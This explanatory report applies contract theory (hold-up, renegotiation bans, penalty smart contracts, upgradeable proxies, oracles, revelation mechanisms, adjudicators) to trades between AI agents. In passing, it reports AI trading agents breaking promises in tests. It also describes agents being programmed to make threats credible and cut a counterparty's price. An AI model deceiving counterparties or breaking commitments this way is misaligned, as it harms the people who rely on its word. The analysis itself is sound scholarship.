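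A board that oversees transfers to and from Gnosis Chain, one of the blockchains affected, also temporarily stopped several major assets from leaving the chain. About a month later, the network's participants changed the ledger, as Ethereum's had done in 2016, and recovered a reported $9.4 million. A newer version of Balancer's exchange, already running before the attack, gives the power to pause to an emergency committee with a limited mandate.

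## Can the parties bind themselves not to renegotiate?

The parties, like committees and key-holders, can change an agreement. They can sign new terms whenever they both want to, and sometimes they should. Suppose the two agents in the data sale have agreed on a price of 75, but before the seller starts work, the cost of preparing the data rises from 60 to 80. The data is still worth 100 to the buyer. At 75 the seller would lose 5, so it will walk away if it can do so for free. A new price of 90 would save the sale and give each side a gain of 10.

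Suppose the cost stays at 60, but after the seller has spent it, the buyer's agent says it will pay only 50. This is hold-up again, and the signed price of 75 does not prevent it. The seller could deliver the data and sue, but on the earlier figures for a signed and hashed record, it could expect to keep only about 30 after legal costs, so it does better to accept 50.

In both cases the log contains an amendment that both agents validly signed. Nobody can tell from the signatures whether the new price rescued the deal or exploited the seller.

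### Alaska Packers v Domenico

American judges faced this difficulty in *Alaska Packers v Domenico* (1902). The Alaska Packers' Association hired fishermen in San Francisco to catch salmon for its cannery at Pyramid Harbor, Alaska. It promised each man $50 for the season plus two cents a fish. Once the company had shipped them north, the men refused to fish for less than $100 plus the two cents. The company agreed, but when the men returned to San Francisco it paid only the original $50, and they sued.

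The trial court ruled for the fishermen because the company had accepted the new terms. The appeal court reversed the decision. It held that the men had given nothing in return for the extra money, since they had promised only the work they already owed.

*Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* (Holden and Malani 2019) uses the case to show how hard it is for an outsider to recognise hold-up. The law professor Debora Threedy found evidence both for and against hold-up. The fishermen may have honestly believed that the company's reused nets were inadequate. The company had insurance against losses at a single cannery and could buy fish from local tribes, so it may not have been desperate. But the men seem to have found out on arrival that other fishermen were earning twice as much. The catch that season was also exceptionally large.

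Judges have since mostly abandoned the appeal court's rule, because it also blocked sensible changes and parties could avoid it by adding a token payment. Judges now ask whether one side used an improper threat to get the new terms, or whether unexpected events justified them. The answers depend on the kind of facts that remain unclear in the Alaskan case.

The parties can't prevent renegotiation by forbidding amendments in the original contract. According to Holden and Malani, American courts do not enforce such clauses. If two parties can agree to change a contract, they can also agree to drop the clause against changing it.

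### A contract that controls its own renegotiation

Economists have designed contracts that allow renegotiation but fix who has the bargaining power and what happens if the talks fail. Holden and Malani explain one such design, by Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey (1994), using invented figures for Apple and the glass-maker Corning.

Apple wants to buy one order of glass from Corning, and each company can first make an investment that costs it 5. Apple's investment, perhaps a marketing campaign, raises the value of the glass to Apple from 32 to 40. Corning's investment lowers its production cost from 16 to 10. If both invest, the trade produces a gain of 40 − 10 − 5 − 5 = 20. If neither does, the gain is 32 − 16 = 16.

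Under an ordinary contract, Apple and Corning would bargain over the price after investing and split the gain equally. Apple would keep only 4 of the 8 that its investment added, and Corning would keep only 3 of the 6 that it saved. Each would get back less than the 5 it invested, so neither invests.

The 1994 design works as follows:

1. The contract gives Corning the right to a default trade, in which Apple buys five-sixths of the order for 23⅓.
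2. Both companies decide whether to invest.
3. Apple makes one final offer for the whole order.
4. Corning either accepts the offer or demands the default trade.

If Corning has invested, the default trade earns it 23⅓ − 5/6 × 10 = 15. Apple therefore has to offer 25 for the whole order, which also earns Corning 15, or 10 after subtracting the investment of 5. If Corning has not invested, the default trade earns it 23⅓ − 5/6 × 16 = 10. Corning earns the same either way because investing saves it 6 on a whole order, and so 5 on five-sixths of one. A slightly larger default trade would make investing more profitable than not investing.

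Apple has to offer 25 whether or not it has invested. It therefore keeps the whole 8 that its investment adds, so it is willing to spend 5 on it. Apple ends up with 40 − 25 − 5 = 10. Both companies invest, and they share the full gain of 20.

The design depends on both companies following the procedure. If Corning rejects the offer and demands the default trade, one-sixth of the order remains unsold, and selling it would produce another 5. Apple would be tempted to make a second offer, which gives Corning a reason to reject the first. With these figures, both would still invest if they then split that 5 equally. But if Apple could refuse the default trade, they would be back to splitting the whole gain, and neither would invest.

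To choose the right default trade, the companies also need to know roughly what each investment costs and achieves. Holden and Malani add that even slight disagreement about the value or cost of the glass can allow bad outcomes.

### Penalties that a court cannot stop

A penalty clause could make the companies follow the procedure, but courts often refuse to enforce penalties larger than the harm done. If Corning received the money, it might invest too much because it would be protected against loss, so the penalty should go to an outsider. But Apple and Corning would then both rather cancel the payment and share the savings.

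Holden and Malani imagine a machine that holds a pile of cash and burns it if the owner breaks the rules or if anyone, even a judge, tries to switch the machine off. They argue that a smart contract is a cheaper version of this machine. The contract would fine Apple for refusing the default trade or for making a second offer. It would send the fine to randomly generated accounts and publish their keys, so that the first person to use them could take the money. It could also enforce revelation mechanisms, such as Maskin and Tirole's announcements and fines, which also require a commitment not to renegotiate.

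Parties that know too little to design a default trade can use a cruder method and fine any change of terms. In the data sale, suppose there is a 10% chance that the cost will rise to 80 before the seller starts. With a complete ban on renegotiation, the sale fails in those cases, so the average gain is 0.9 × 40 = 36. The average gain would be 38 if the parties could renegotiate honestly, but it is zero if they can renegotiate and the seller expects hold-up. The ban is worthwhile here, but it would be a bad choice in a business where costs often change and few investments are at risk.

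Apple would have good reason to ask a court to stop the fine. Holden and Malani reply that a judge can't reverse a blockchain payment without controlling most of the network, just as a judge can't order a company's share price to rise. A judge might instead order Corning to compensate Apple, but the program could then raise Apple's fine by the same amount, so Apple would gain nothing from the lawsuit.

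They also doubt that governments will ban such contracts, because banks and other firms find blockchains valuable and both parties want the penalty when they sign. They expect courts to intervene mainly for people who were unsophisticated or under pressure. In the book version, Holden and Malani (2021) likewise argue that courts may accept these devices when sophisticated parties chose them in advance.

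The reply about reversing payments is stronger than the rest. If Apple sues before breaking the rules, a judge could order both companies to replace the contract and could punish their managers for refusing. The program could raise the fine after a judgment only if an oracle reported the judgment and the program held, or could reach, enough of Apple's money until then, perhaps for years. Blockchain payments can also sometimes be reversed, as The DAO's losses were, although a network is unlikely to rewrite its ledger for one commercial dispute.

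Holden and Malani acknowledge that the parties need enough assets to pay the fines and that the program would punish honest mistakes. For example, Apple might accidentally send a draft of its final offer and be unable to withdraw it.

Malani advised Perlin, a computing company that uses blockchain, and he and Holden were both consultants to a blockchain startup when they wrote the 2019 version. They disclose these interests and say that neither is relevant to the question. In their slides, *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem?*, they also say that the work is not "blockchain advocacy".

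### Second agreements and side payments

A program can prevent the parties from changing its terms, but they can still make another agreement elsewhere. Suppose no test can distinguish good data from bad, so the agents use the kind of contract described earlier, which lets the buyer either pay 75 for the file or reject it. This gives the seller a reason to prepare good data only if rejection is final.

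The buyer can instead reject good data and offer 50 for it a minute later under a new contract. The seller has a finished product and no other customer, so the new sale would bring them a combined gain of 100. Both therefore want to sign the new contract, whatever they promised before.

Holden and Malani foresee a better disguised version, in which the buyer's agent could threaten to reject the data unless the seller promises a discount of 25 on next month's purchase. The buyer then accepts this month's data at 75, as the program requires.

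Holden and Malani propose giving the program access to the parties' bank accounts and messages as well as the blockchain, and fining the parties for making a second deal. This would also punish honest repeat business. Fining only later deals at a lower price would still penalize parties who lowered the price because costs had fallen. Holden and Malani admit that the program could not monitor conversations in person or accounts at banks that don't provide access, and in their slides they make the ban on renegotiation depend on whether the parties can make side payments.

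The fine also has to outweigh the 100 the parties gain from a second sale. If the program detects such a sale one time in five, the fine must be at least 500. Locking up 500 for 30 days, at 10% a year, costs about 4, or a tenth of the gain from the original trade. Many companies could also trade through a subsidiary or offer a favour instead of money, which would lower the chance of detection and raise the necessary fine.

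### When a renegotiable contract is no better than none

Che and Hausch proved in 1999 that the seller's problem in this example is general. The best possible contract can be no better than none when the investments mainly benefit the other side, no outsider can verify them, and the parties cannot rule out renegotiation.

If nobody outside can judge the data, the sale meets all these conditions, since the seller spends 60 to create value for the buyer. Under a contract that pays 75 for any file, the seller gets paid even if the file is worthless. A contract with a right to reject leads to the second offer of 50, the same amount the seller would get without a contract. In all three cases, the seller gains less from preparing the data than the 60 it spends.

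The Apple and Corning design avoids this problem because each company's investment improves its own position. Apple's investment makes the glass more valuable to Apple, and Corning's lowers its own production costs.

Segal reached a similar conclusion in 1999 from a different condition, the number of goods the parties might want to trade. Suppose the buyer will need one of a thousand possible data sets, and the agents learn which one only after they have invested. A contract that fixes the price of one particular data set will nearly always price the wrong one, and the parties must then bargain over the right one. If no outsider can tell which good is the right one and the parties can renegotiate, the advantage of the best contract over no contract shrinks towards zero as the number of possible goods grows. *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, Hart and Moore's reply to Maskin and Tirole,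 relies on a similar model.

In all three models, a binding promise not to renegotiate would make contracts valuable again. Holden and Malani's proposal could therefore restore that value if it worked, but a contract might achieve little if the parties could use side deals to evade the commitment.

These models are less informative about ordinary contracts. Maskin and Tirole describe them as specific cases with many constraints, and in practice outsiders can often verify something. In the earlier version of the data sale, a deposit of 25 and a test that caught 60% of worthless files were enough to keep the seller honest. That contract doesn't need a ban on renegotiation, because the program pays for any file that passes and the buyer can't reject it.

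### Agents that cannot reopen the terms

AI agents make renegotiation much cheaper. People rarely reopen a contract to gain 25 if a lawyer would charge them several hundred. An agent can demand new terms in every deal at almost no cost, and can wait until just before the deadline, when the other side has no time to find an alternative. Honest adjustments become cheaper too, but agents might not make them, as Huang and colleagues found in their fishing experiment.

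The ability to copy agents creates another weakness. If the buyer can run the same model as the seller's agent and guess its instructions, the buyer can rehearse the negotiation thousands of times and learn the lowest price the agent is likely to accept. A copy of the buyer's agent could also make a side deal under a new key, and a program that monitors only the original agent's accounts would miss it.

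An AI agent can lack the power to change the terms of an agreement. A human negotiator who blames the boss for a refusal may be bluffing, but a seller could give its agent a signing key that does not work for amendments and let the buyer verify this before either side signs. The buyer then has nothing to gain by pressing the agent for a lower price.

In *Alaska Packers*, the appeal court assumed that the superintendent who agreed to the higher pay had authority to do so. A restricted signing key would at least give two companies clear evidence of whether an agent had such authority.

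The seller's principal can still overrule its agent. Once the seller has spent the 60, its principal would rather have 50 than nothing, so a buyer that gets no answer from the agent will try to reach the principal. The restriction is therefore credible only if the principal can't or won't respond in time. That is plausible for small trades, where a manager's time may be worth more than the whole sale, but when millions are at stake, someone will respond.

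The buyer's principal has the same power over its own agent. It could program the agent never to reopen a deal, which would reassure sellers, and then replace the agent after a seller had invested. To prevent this, the principal would have to give up its own control of the payment as well as take away the agent's freedom to negotiate.

### How many smart contracts can change?

A principal could bind itself not to renegotiate by putting the money in a smart contract that nobody can alter. Developers have long been able to choose whether their contracts can be altered, so the contracts they have published give some evidence of how much rigidity people want.

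Code on Ethereum normally cannot change after it is published. Ethereum's guide *Upgrading smart contracts* notes that this can prevent developers from repairing a faulty contract. Many developers get around this with a proxy, a permanent program that holds the money and the records, and forwards each request to a second program containing the rules. To upgrade the contract, they leave the old rules in place and point the proxy to new ones. In the data sale, whoever controlled the proxy could change the price from 75 to 50 without the seller's signature. This is a greater threat to commitment than renegotiation, which requires both sides to agree.

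ConsenSys Diligence's *Upgradeability Is a Bug* (2019) argues that users can trust a smart contract because its author can't affect what it does, and that an upgradeable contract loses this advantage.

Most smart contracts, by number, are not upgradeable. Qasse, Hamdaqa and Jónsson (2024), in *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design*, found that 3% of 44 million Ethereum contracts were upgradeable. The figures in *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025) imply that about 4.6% of 50 million were. *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications* (2024) found that 1.94 million of 60 million contracts, or 3.2%, were upgradeable, but about 1.5 million of the upgradeable ones were identical contracts created for sellers on the marketplace OpenSea.

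Owners seldom use their power to upgrade contracts, though estimates vary widely. Qasse and colleagues detected upgrades in 0.34% of upgradeable contracts, and *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) found them in 1.8% of 32,186 proxies. Wang, He and colleagues put the figure at about 10% for Ethereum and BSC, another large blockchain, in *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025). They looked for any change in the code that a contract relied on, whereas Qasse and colleagues used the notices that contracts following certain standards publish when they change.

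These percentages give too much weight to contracts that nobody uses. In Qasse and colleagues' data, 90% of contracts had only one transaction, usually their own creation. *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts* leaves out mass-produced copies and still finds about 92,000 upgradeable contracts, which held roughly a million ether and had taken part in 96 million transactions. Flexibility also seems normal for bridges, which move tokens between blockchains and can hold very large sums. Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand (2026), in *Lessons Not Learned*, report that most bridge contracts are proxies.

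The power to upgrade often belongs to very few people. Of 7,470 upgradeable contracts active on Ethereum between September 2020 and July 2021, 48% were each controlled by a single private key, and at least another 13% by wallets that require several signatures. The rest were controlled by votes of token holders or by arrangements that were harder to identify.

Voting power can be less widely shared than it appears. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) cites a finding that, in the lending system Compound, as few as three voters on average held a majority of the votes cast. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026), which examined 48 organisations with large treasuries, notes that some let a central authority veto the result of a vote.

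Users may not have knowingly accepted all this. Wang and colleagues found that the main blockchain explorers, the websites where people look up contracts, failed to recognise 77% of the contracts that had changed. An AI agent could check for a proxy itself before paying, and should also check who can change the code and how quickly.

Flexible contracts have led to large losses when the wrong person gained control of them. Wang and colleagues attribute $115 million in losses to 14 incidents in which someone inserted malicious code through an upgrade. Ten of the bridge attacks that Ahmadvand and colleagues list involved stolen or misused administrative keys and cost $176 million. At one bridge, DIMO, the money was gone 24 seconds after a malicious upgrade.

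Ahmadvand and colleagues rate bridges on their upgrade delays, giving the highest rating to those that wait at least 48 hours before new code takes effect, so that people have time to react. Two agents could delay amendments to their agreement in a similar way. If the data were due tomorrow, the buyer could not get a lower price into the program in time, but the parties to a year-long contract could still respond to rising costs. The delay would not stop a buyer with the right to reject the data from demanding a rebate of 25 outside the program.

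## How can disputed facts be established?

Even if nobody can change the terms of an agreement, the parties may disagree about the facts. Suppose the data contract requires 95% of the entries to be accurate. Both agents have signed a log entry saying that the file arrived on Monday, and the file's hash matches the one the seller promised. The seller's agent then logs that the data meets the standard, and the buyer's agent logs that it does not. One of these log entries is false, but the ledger protects both from alteration.

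The log narrows the dispute to whether the data is good enough. The buyer can't claim that the file came late, and neither side can present a different file as the one delivered. But the quality of the data is harder to prove than a delivery date.

### Facts that software can and can't check

| Kind of fact | Example | Evidence | What the parties still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computation** | The file contains no duplicates | A cryptographic proof, or a second run of the same program | The program tests for the right thing, and its input is genuine |
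| **Event on the ledger** | The buyer put 75 into escrow | The ledger itself | The network will not rewrite its history |
| **Measurement** | A warehouse was at 4°C at noon | A reading signed by the sensor | The sensor's maker, its installer and whoever guards its key |
| **Outside event** | A regulator banned the data | A report from an oracle | The oracle is honest and well informed |
| **Quality** | The data suits the buyer's purpose | Somebody's judgement | Whoever judges is competent and impartial |

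A proof of computation shows that a particular program, given a file with a particular hash, produced a particular result. The seller could use one to prove that its file has a million entries and no duplicates, without letting the buyer see the file before paying. But a file with a million different invented entries would pass the same test.

Measuring devices can sign data at the source. If the data consists of temperature readings from warehouses, each sensor could sign its readings with a key stored inside it. The seller couldn't then change a reading without invalidating the signature, but it could still make the readings misleading by putting the sensor in a refrigerator.

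For most other events, a smart contract depends on an oracle to report what happened. A program can't read data outside its own ledger, so its decisions about the outside world are only as reliable as the reports it receives. Developers call this the "oracle problem". One remedy is to ask several reporters and accept the majority answer. If five reporters each make a mistake 10% of the time, independently of one another, the majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time. This doesn't help if they all copy the same website. Reporters can also be bribed. A buyer that would save 75 through a false report could pay three of the five reporters 20 each and still be 15 better off. Reporters can be required to post deposits that they lose for lying, but then somebody has to decide who lied, and some systems leave that to a vote of token holders.

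The parties can turn part of a dispute about quality into a measurement by agreeing on a test. For example, the seller publishes the hash of its file, a random draw then picks 200 entries, and an inspector compares them with the original records. The seller has to publish the hash before the draw, because if it already knew the sample, it could correct only those 200 entries. Suppose the file fails if more than 15 of the 200 entries are wrong. A file that is exactly 95% accurate would fail about 4% of the time, and a file that is 90% accurate would pass about one time in seven. A larger sample would reduce both kinds of error but take longer to inspect.

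An accurate file may still be useless to the buyer, and both agents may know it. The agents could name a judge in advance, as Ciliberto and colleagues do with their fixed expert. Economists have also looked for ways to make the parties admit what they know.

### A mechanism that rewards the truth

*Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Moore and Repullo, 1988) deals with facts that the parties can observe but a court cannot verify. Its contracts make the outcome depend on what the parties report, because a court can enforce that without knowing the truth. The contracts with recorded messages in Hart and Moore's model do the same.

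The simplest rule asks both parties to state the data's quality at the same time and fines them both if they disagree. If each expects the other to tell the truth, both do best by telling the truth. But as Holden and Malani explain, the rule supports lying equally well. If each expects the other to call good data bad, both will do so to avoid the fine.

Moore and Repullo rule out lying by having the parties move in turn. One party makes a report, and the other can accept or challenge it. After a challenge, the first party chooses between two options, designed so that its choice depends on the truth. Maskin and Tirole's procedure for unforeseen events uses the same idea.

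Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, give an example that they take from Hart and Moore. An item is worth 14 to the buyer if its quality is high and 10 if its quality is low. The parties want the buyer to pay exactly what the item is worth, and they agree on these rules:

1. The buyer reports "high" or "low". If it reports "high", it pays 14 and the sale is over.
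2. If the buyer reports "low", the seller can accept a price of 10 or challenge the report.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9. It can then buy the item at a test price of 6.
4. If the buyer accepts this test offer, the seller gets both the 6 and the fine.
5. If the buyer refuses, the seller must pay a fine of 9 too. An outsider keeps both fines, and a lottery gives each side an equal chance of getting the item.

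The table shows what each side ends up with, with the buyer listed first. Like the example, it leaves out the seller's production costs and assumes that if the seller wins the lottery, it values the item as much as the buyer does.

| | High quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer reports "high"** | 0, 14 | −4, 14 |
| **Buyer reports "low", seller accepts** | 4, 10 | 0, 10 |
| **Seller challenges, buyer takes the test offer** | −1, 15 | −5, 15 |
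| **Seller challenges, buyer refuses the test offer** | −2, −2 | −4, −4 |

Suppose the quality is high but the buyer reports "low". If the seller challenges, the buyer loses its 9 whatever it does next. It then takes the test offer, which gains it 14 − 6 = 8, because the alternative, a half chance of the item, is worth only 7. The seller can predict this, so it challenges and gets 15 instead of 10. The buyer ends up with −9 + 8 = −1, but would have got 0 by telling the truth.

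If the quality is low, the test offer is worth only 10 − 6 = 4 to the buyer, while the half chance is worth 5, so the buyer would refuse the offer. That would leave the seller with −4 instead of 10, so the seller does not challenge. In theory, then, the buyer always tells the truth and nobody pays a fine.

The buyer might try to prevent a challenge by threatening to refuse the test offer even if the quality is high. A purely self-interested seller would ignore this threat from a purely self-interested buyer, since the buyer would lose 1 by carrying it out. The mechanism depends on the seller's confidence that the buyer will not accept this loss.

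In 2019 the economist Joshua Gans proposed putting mechanisms of this kind into smart contracts, and so did Holden and Malani. In the example, the item for sale is worth at most 14, and each side would need to have 9 available for fines. Holden and Malani suggest that the parties could borrow against the assets they lock up, or that the program could borrow on behalf of whoever has to pay a fine. A lender would agree only if that party had enough assets elsewhere.

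Holden and Malani also note that companies rarely, if ever, use such mechanisms. They doubt that complexity is the main reason, because some arbitration procedures are more complicated. A more serious obstacle may be how much the parties need to know about each other.

### When the parties are almost certain

The example assumes that the quality is common knowledge, meaning that both parties know it, each knows the other knows it, and so on without end. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues prove that the truthful outcome can disappear if the parties are even slightly less certain.

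In their first case, each side gets a signal about the quality. Both signals are nearly always right, but the buyer's is much more reliable. Suppose high and low quality are equally likely and the seller's signal is right 99% of the time. The seller sees a high signal, so it is 99% sure that the quality is high. The buyer then reports "low". If the seller believes that buyers are honest, it must conclude that the buyer saw a low signal. Under their formula, it should now be 99.5% sure that the quality is low, so it accepts the report.

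A buyer that expects this can report "low" every time and save 4 whenever the quality is high. Honest reporting can't be stable, because the seller's belief in the buyer's honesty makes lying safe. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues also rule out a milder version, in which the parties occasionally lie or make mistaken challenges but do so less and less often as the signals improve.

In the second case, the signals go wrong in a different pattern, and the buyer always reports "low". If the seller challenged, the buyer would refuse the test offer, taking the challenge as a sign that the seller had seen a low signal. The seller expects this refusal and so never challenges. High-quality items then sell for 10, and the seller gains nothing by providing them.

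They extend this second result to every mechanism that has a finite number of possible moves and is meant to make the buyer pay more for an item it values more. Whatever the design of the stages, some very small doubt will create an equilibrium with the wrong price. The parties may not end up in that equilibrium, since a better one may also exist.

*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation*, a 2016 Bank of England working paper, objects that the theorem allows for too many kinds of doubt, because each side usually knows its own preferences better than the other does. This reasonably describes the data sale, in which the buyer knows best what the data is worth to it. But the buyer is also better informed in the first case, and honest reporting still fails there.

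### What people did in the laboratory

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, tested a similar mechanism on 348 students in Melbourne, half buyers and half sellers, who played for real money. In each of 20 rounds, a buyer and a seller traded a container worth either 70 or 20 to the buyer, and the price was half the value the buyer reported. If the seller challenged the report, the buyer paid a fine of 25 and was then offered the container at a test price, which was 25 if they had reported 20 and 75 if they had reported 70. If the buyer refused, there was no sale and the seller also paid 25.

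The students learned the value by drawing a coloured ball from the container. In ten of the rounds, containers worth 70 held only red balls and containers worth 20 held only blue balls, so both players knew the value for certain. In the other ten, either 5% or 10% of the balls were the wrong colour, and the buyer and seller drew separately.

| Balls of the wrong colour | Buyers who saw red but reported 20 | Sellers who saw red and challenged a report of 20 | Sellers who saw blue and challenged a report of 20 |
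|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 30.8% | 93.4% | 4.8% |
| **5%** | 45.9% | 85.2% | 20.7% |
| **10%** | 52.2% | 88.6% | 18.8% |

The first row is the most surprising. When everyone knew the value, sellers nearly always challenged lies and buyers who had lied nearly always took the test offer, as the theory predicts. Yet buyers lied almost a third of the time. The rate fell with practice, but only to about a quarter.

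The buyers were afraid that sellers would challenge them for telling the truth. In a follow-up experiment with 90 people, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues paid buyers to accurately estimate what sellers would do. On average, buyers thought there was a 30.4% chance that sellers would challenge an honest report of 70, but the actual figure was 9.1%. Buyers put the chance of a challenge after a lie at 58.7%, but it was actually 85%.

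These errors are large enough to make lying look more profitable than telling the truth. A buyer with a container worth 70 who tells the truth earns 35 if the seller accepts and loses 25 if the seller challenges. A buyer who lies earns 60 if the seller accepts and 20 if the seller challenges. Under the average buyer's beliefs, telling the truth earns 0.696 × 35 − 0.304 × 25, or about 17, on average, and lying earns 0.413 × 60 + 0.587 × 20, or about 37. Under the real frequencies, telling the truth earns about 30 and lying about 26.

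Some buyers did not correct the mistake with experience. About a quarter of the buyers in the follow-up lied in each of the last ten rounds, and a buyer who always lies never finds out how sellers respond to the truth. Of the honest reports, 73% came from buyers whose stated beliefs implied that lying would have earned them more. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues conclude that much of the honesty in the experiment came from people's preference for telling the truth rather than from the fines.

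Outcomes were worse when the value was uncertain, as the 2012 theory predicts. In another set of sessions, only 1% of the balls were the wrong colour, and buyers lied roughly as often as when 5% were.

Lies became much less common when Aghion, Fehr and colleagues removed the seller's option to challenge a report of 70, which a seller never has a good reason to use. Among players who had already practised for ten rounds, lies fell to 7.1% when the value was certain, but were still at 27% when 10% of the balls were the wrong colour. This version suits a sale in which only the buyer has something to reveal, but it would not be enough if the seller also had to report its costs.

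### Buyers who retaliate

The Melbourne experiment made it expensive for a buyer to punish a seller for a challenge. A buyer caught lying could refuse the test offer out of anger, but would lose 45 to make the seller lose 75, or 60 cents for each dollar of damage. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) studied this anger in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* and found that large fines lead people to retaliate even when the challenge was justified.

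Aghion, Fehr and colleagues cite estimates from an earlier version of that study that buyers would give up between 17 and 46 cents to destroy a dollar of the seller's earnings. Revenge costs far less in the example with values of 14 and 10. A buyer caught lying loses only 1 by refusing the test offer, while the seller loses 17, so each dollar of damage costs the buyer about 6 cents. Many people would refuse. A seller who expected them to would not challenge the lie, and the buyer would get the high-quality item for 10.

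A designer can make revenge more expensive by changing the fines and test prices, as the Melbourne experiment did. Fehr and colleagues used their findings to develop a new mechanism, under which people told the truth at high rates. In *Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work*, Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023) have since developed a family of two-stage mechanisms called simultaneous report mechanisms. They prove that these still work when people have small doubts about the facts, and one of them performed well in the laboratory both with and without such doubts. The failures of the older design are therefore a poor reason to give up on revelation mechanisms altogether.

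### Would AI agents do better?

AI agents might calculate better than the students in the Melbourne experiment, but the students' main difficulty was predicting each other. Most of them calculated well enough to make the right choice once they reached the later stages.

A shared log could help with that. Challenging a report of "high" is always a mistake, so anyone can count these challenges without knowing the item's true quality. A buyer's agent could look up the seller's record and see that it had challenged, say, 2 of the last 500 reports of "high" it received. The buyer's agent would then have no reason to share the students' fear of reporting honestly. This works only if the same agent, or at least the same principal, responded to all 500 reports. The buyer also learns little about how the seller treats reports of "low", because the log does not show which of those were true.

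Agents can also reduce doubts about the item itself by running the same tests on the same file and logging the results, so that both have the same evidence. But the value of the data depends partly on the buyer's business, which the seller can't inspect. The sessions with 1% of the balls in the wrong colour suggest that, for people at least, removing most of the doubt may not be enough.

Honesty could make disputed facts easier to establish. Kartik, Tercieux and Holden show that, under certain conditions, much simpler mechanisms can work if the parties have even a slight preference for telling the truth. A developer could train such a preference into an agent. But the broken promises in Shi and colleagues' tests suggest that nobody should assume a trading agent is honest by default. A preference for honesty would also be as hard to show to a stranger as prosociality.

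An AI agent has no obvious reason to retaliate out of anger, although it may have learned to do so from human writing. Its principal might also want it to retaliate. In the example with values of 14 and 10, suppose the buyer's principal programs its agent to refuse every test offer and proves this to the seller. The seller would get −2 by challenging a false report of "low" and 10 by accepting it, so it would accept, and the buyer would pay 10 for an item worth 14.

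Moore and Repullo could safely ignore the buyer's threat in their design, but the buyer now has its own commitment device, which makes the threat credible. A rule against refusing test offers would not solve this, since an honest buyer with a low-quality item has to be free to refuse. The parties would need to stop each other from making such outside commitments, which is about as difficult as stopping side deals.

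## Who decides a dispute?

If no test or mechanism can establish whether the data is good, somebody has to decide who gets the 75 in escrow. The parties might choose a court, an arbitrator, a jury of token holders or an AI model. Their choice matters before any dispute, because the seller will prepare good data only if it expects the adjudicator to tell good data from bad.

Suppose the buyer disputes every delivery, hoping to keep the data and get its money back. Let *a* be the chance that the adjudicator awards the 75 to a seller who delivered good data, and *b* the chance that it awards the 75 to a seller who sent a worthless file. On average, an honest seller earns *a* × 75 − 60 and a cheating seller earns *b* × 75. Honesty pays at least as well when

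*a* − *b* ≥ 60 / 75 = 0.8.

An adjudicator that is equally accurate in both cases must therefore be right at least 90% of the time. If the seller also posts a deposit of 25, which it loses when the ruling goes against it, 85% is enough. Below 85%, an honest seller would lose money on average and refuse the deal. But if the adjudicator always favours the buyer, or tosses a coin, *a* equals *b* and no deposit is large enough to make the seller's commitment credible.

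Adjudicators also differ in cost and in what they can do. UMA and Kleros, which appear in the table, are blockchain systems in which holders of a digital token vote on disputes.

| | Court | Arbitrator | Token-holder jury | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | High | Usually too high for small claims | A bond or fee | Often less than a dollar |
| **Speed** | Months or years | Weeks or months | Days or weeks | Minutes |
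| **Independence** | A public official with no stake in the case | The parties choose and pay the arbitrator, who must disclose conflicts | Voters may have money riding on the result | Depends on who chose the model and who runs it |
| **Evidence** | Can order people to testify and hand over documents | Mostly what the parties submit, with some help from courts | Mostly public information | What the parties submit or the model finds online |
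| **Appeal** | Yes | Rarely on the merits | Larger juries at Kleros, none at UMA | Only if the agreement provides for one |
| **Enforcement** | Can seize assets in its own territory | Through courts in most countries | Only money that a program holds | Only money that a program holds, unless a human arbitrator adopts the ruling |

### The wrong scanner

The Legal Context Protocol's *In Practice* uses an invented dispute to show how an arbitrator might work from a good record. An American hospital network's purchasing agent negotiates a German manufacturer's price for a Model 7500 scanner down from $189,500 to $185,000. The head of procurement signs the terms through the agent, and the manufacturer signs a checkout authorisation that names the model and the price. Seven weeks later a Model 5000 arrives. It sells for $95,000 and has a magnet half as strong, so it doesn't suit the work the radiologists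 had planned.

The manufacturer claims that it shipped what the hospital ordered. Its internal system lists only an "MRI Scanner", without a model number.

| Question | What the record shows | What the arbitrator still needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Which terms applied?** | The hash on the receipt matches the saved terms | Nothing |
| **Which model did the parties agree on?** | The manufacturer's signature covers a Model 7500 | Nothing, unless somebody misused the key |
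| **Who decides?** | The terms name an arbitration service and New York | Nothing, if the hospital's acceptance is valid |
| **Which machine arrived?** | The shipping manifest lists one scanner | A serial number, an inspection or a witness |
| **What did the mistake cost the hospital?** | Nothing | Invoices and testimony |

The arbitrator orders the manufacturer to deliver a Model 7500 within 45 days, or else refund the $185,000 and pay another $15,000 for the hospital's losses. The story doesn't include the arbitrator's basis for the $15,000 figure.

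It also assumes that the crate held a Model 5000. A real manufacturer that had signed an order for a Model 7500 might claim that it shipped one and that the hospital swapped it for an older machine. The log could not refute this, and the manufacturer controls the production records that might. An arbitrator can ask for those records and hold a refusal against the manufacturer, an advantage over a program that can read only what someone sends it.

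The same record would have counted against the hospital if its agent had ordered a Model 5000 by mistake. The American Arbitration Association accepts in *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* that the protocol doesn't solve model mistakes or questions about an agent's authority.

Many purchases will also leave a much less complete record. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready merchants are for AI buyers, describes an agent booking a stay at a resort. The resort's website mentions a mandatory charge but not tax, and the agent's log is the only record of the terms the site displayed. An arbitrator may hesitate to rely on a log that one side made.

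### Enforcing an award abroad

*In Practice* estimates that suing the German manufacturer from Delaware would take 12 to 24 months and cost between $50,000 and $200,000. It gives no comparable figures for arbitration, which also involves fees and lawyers.

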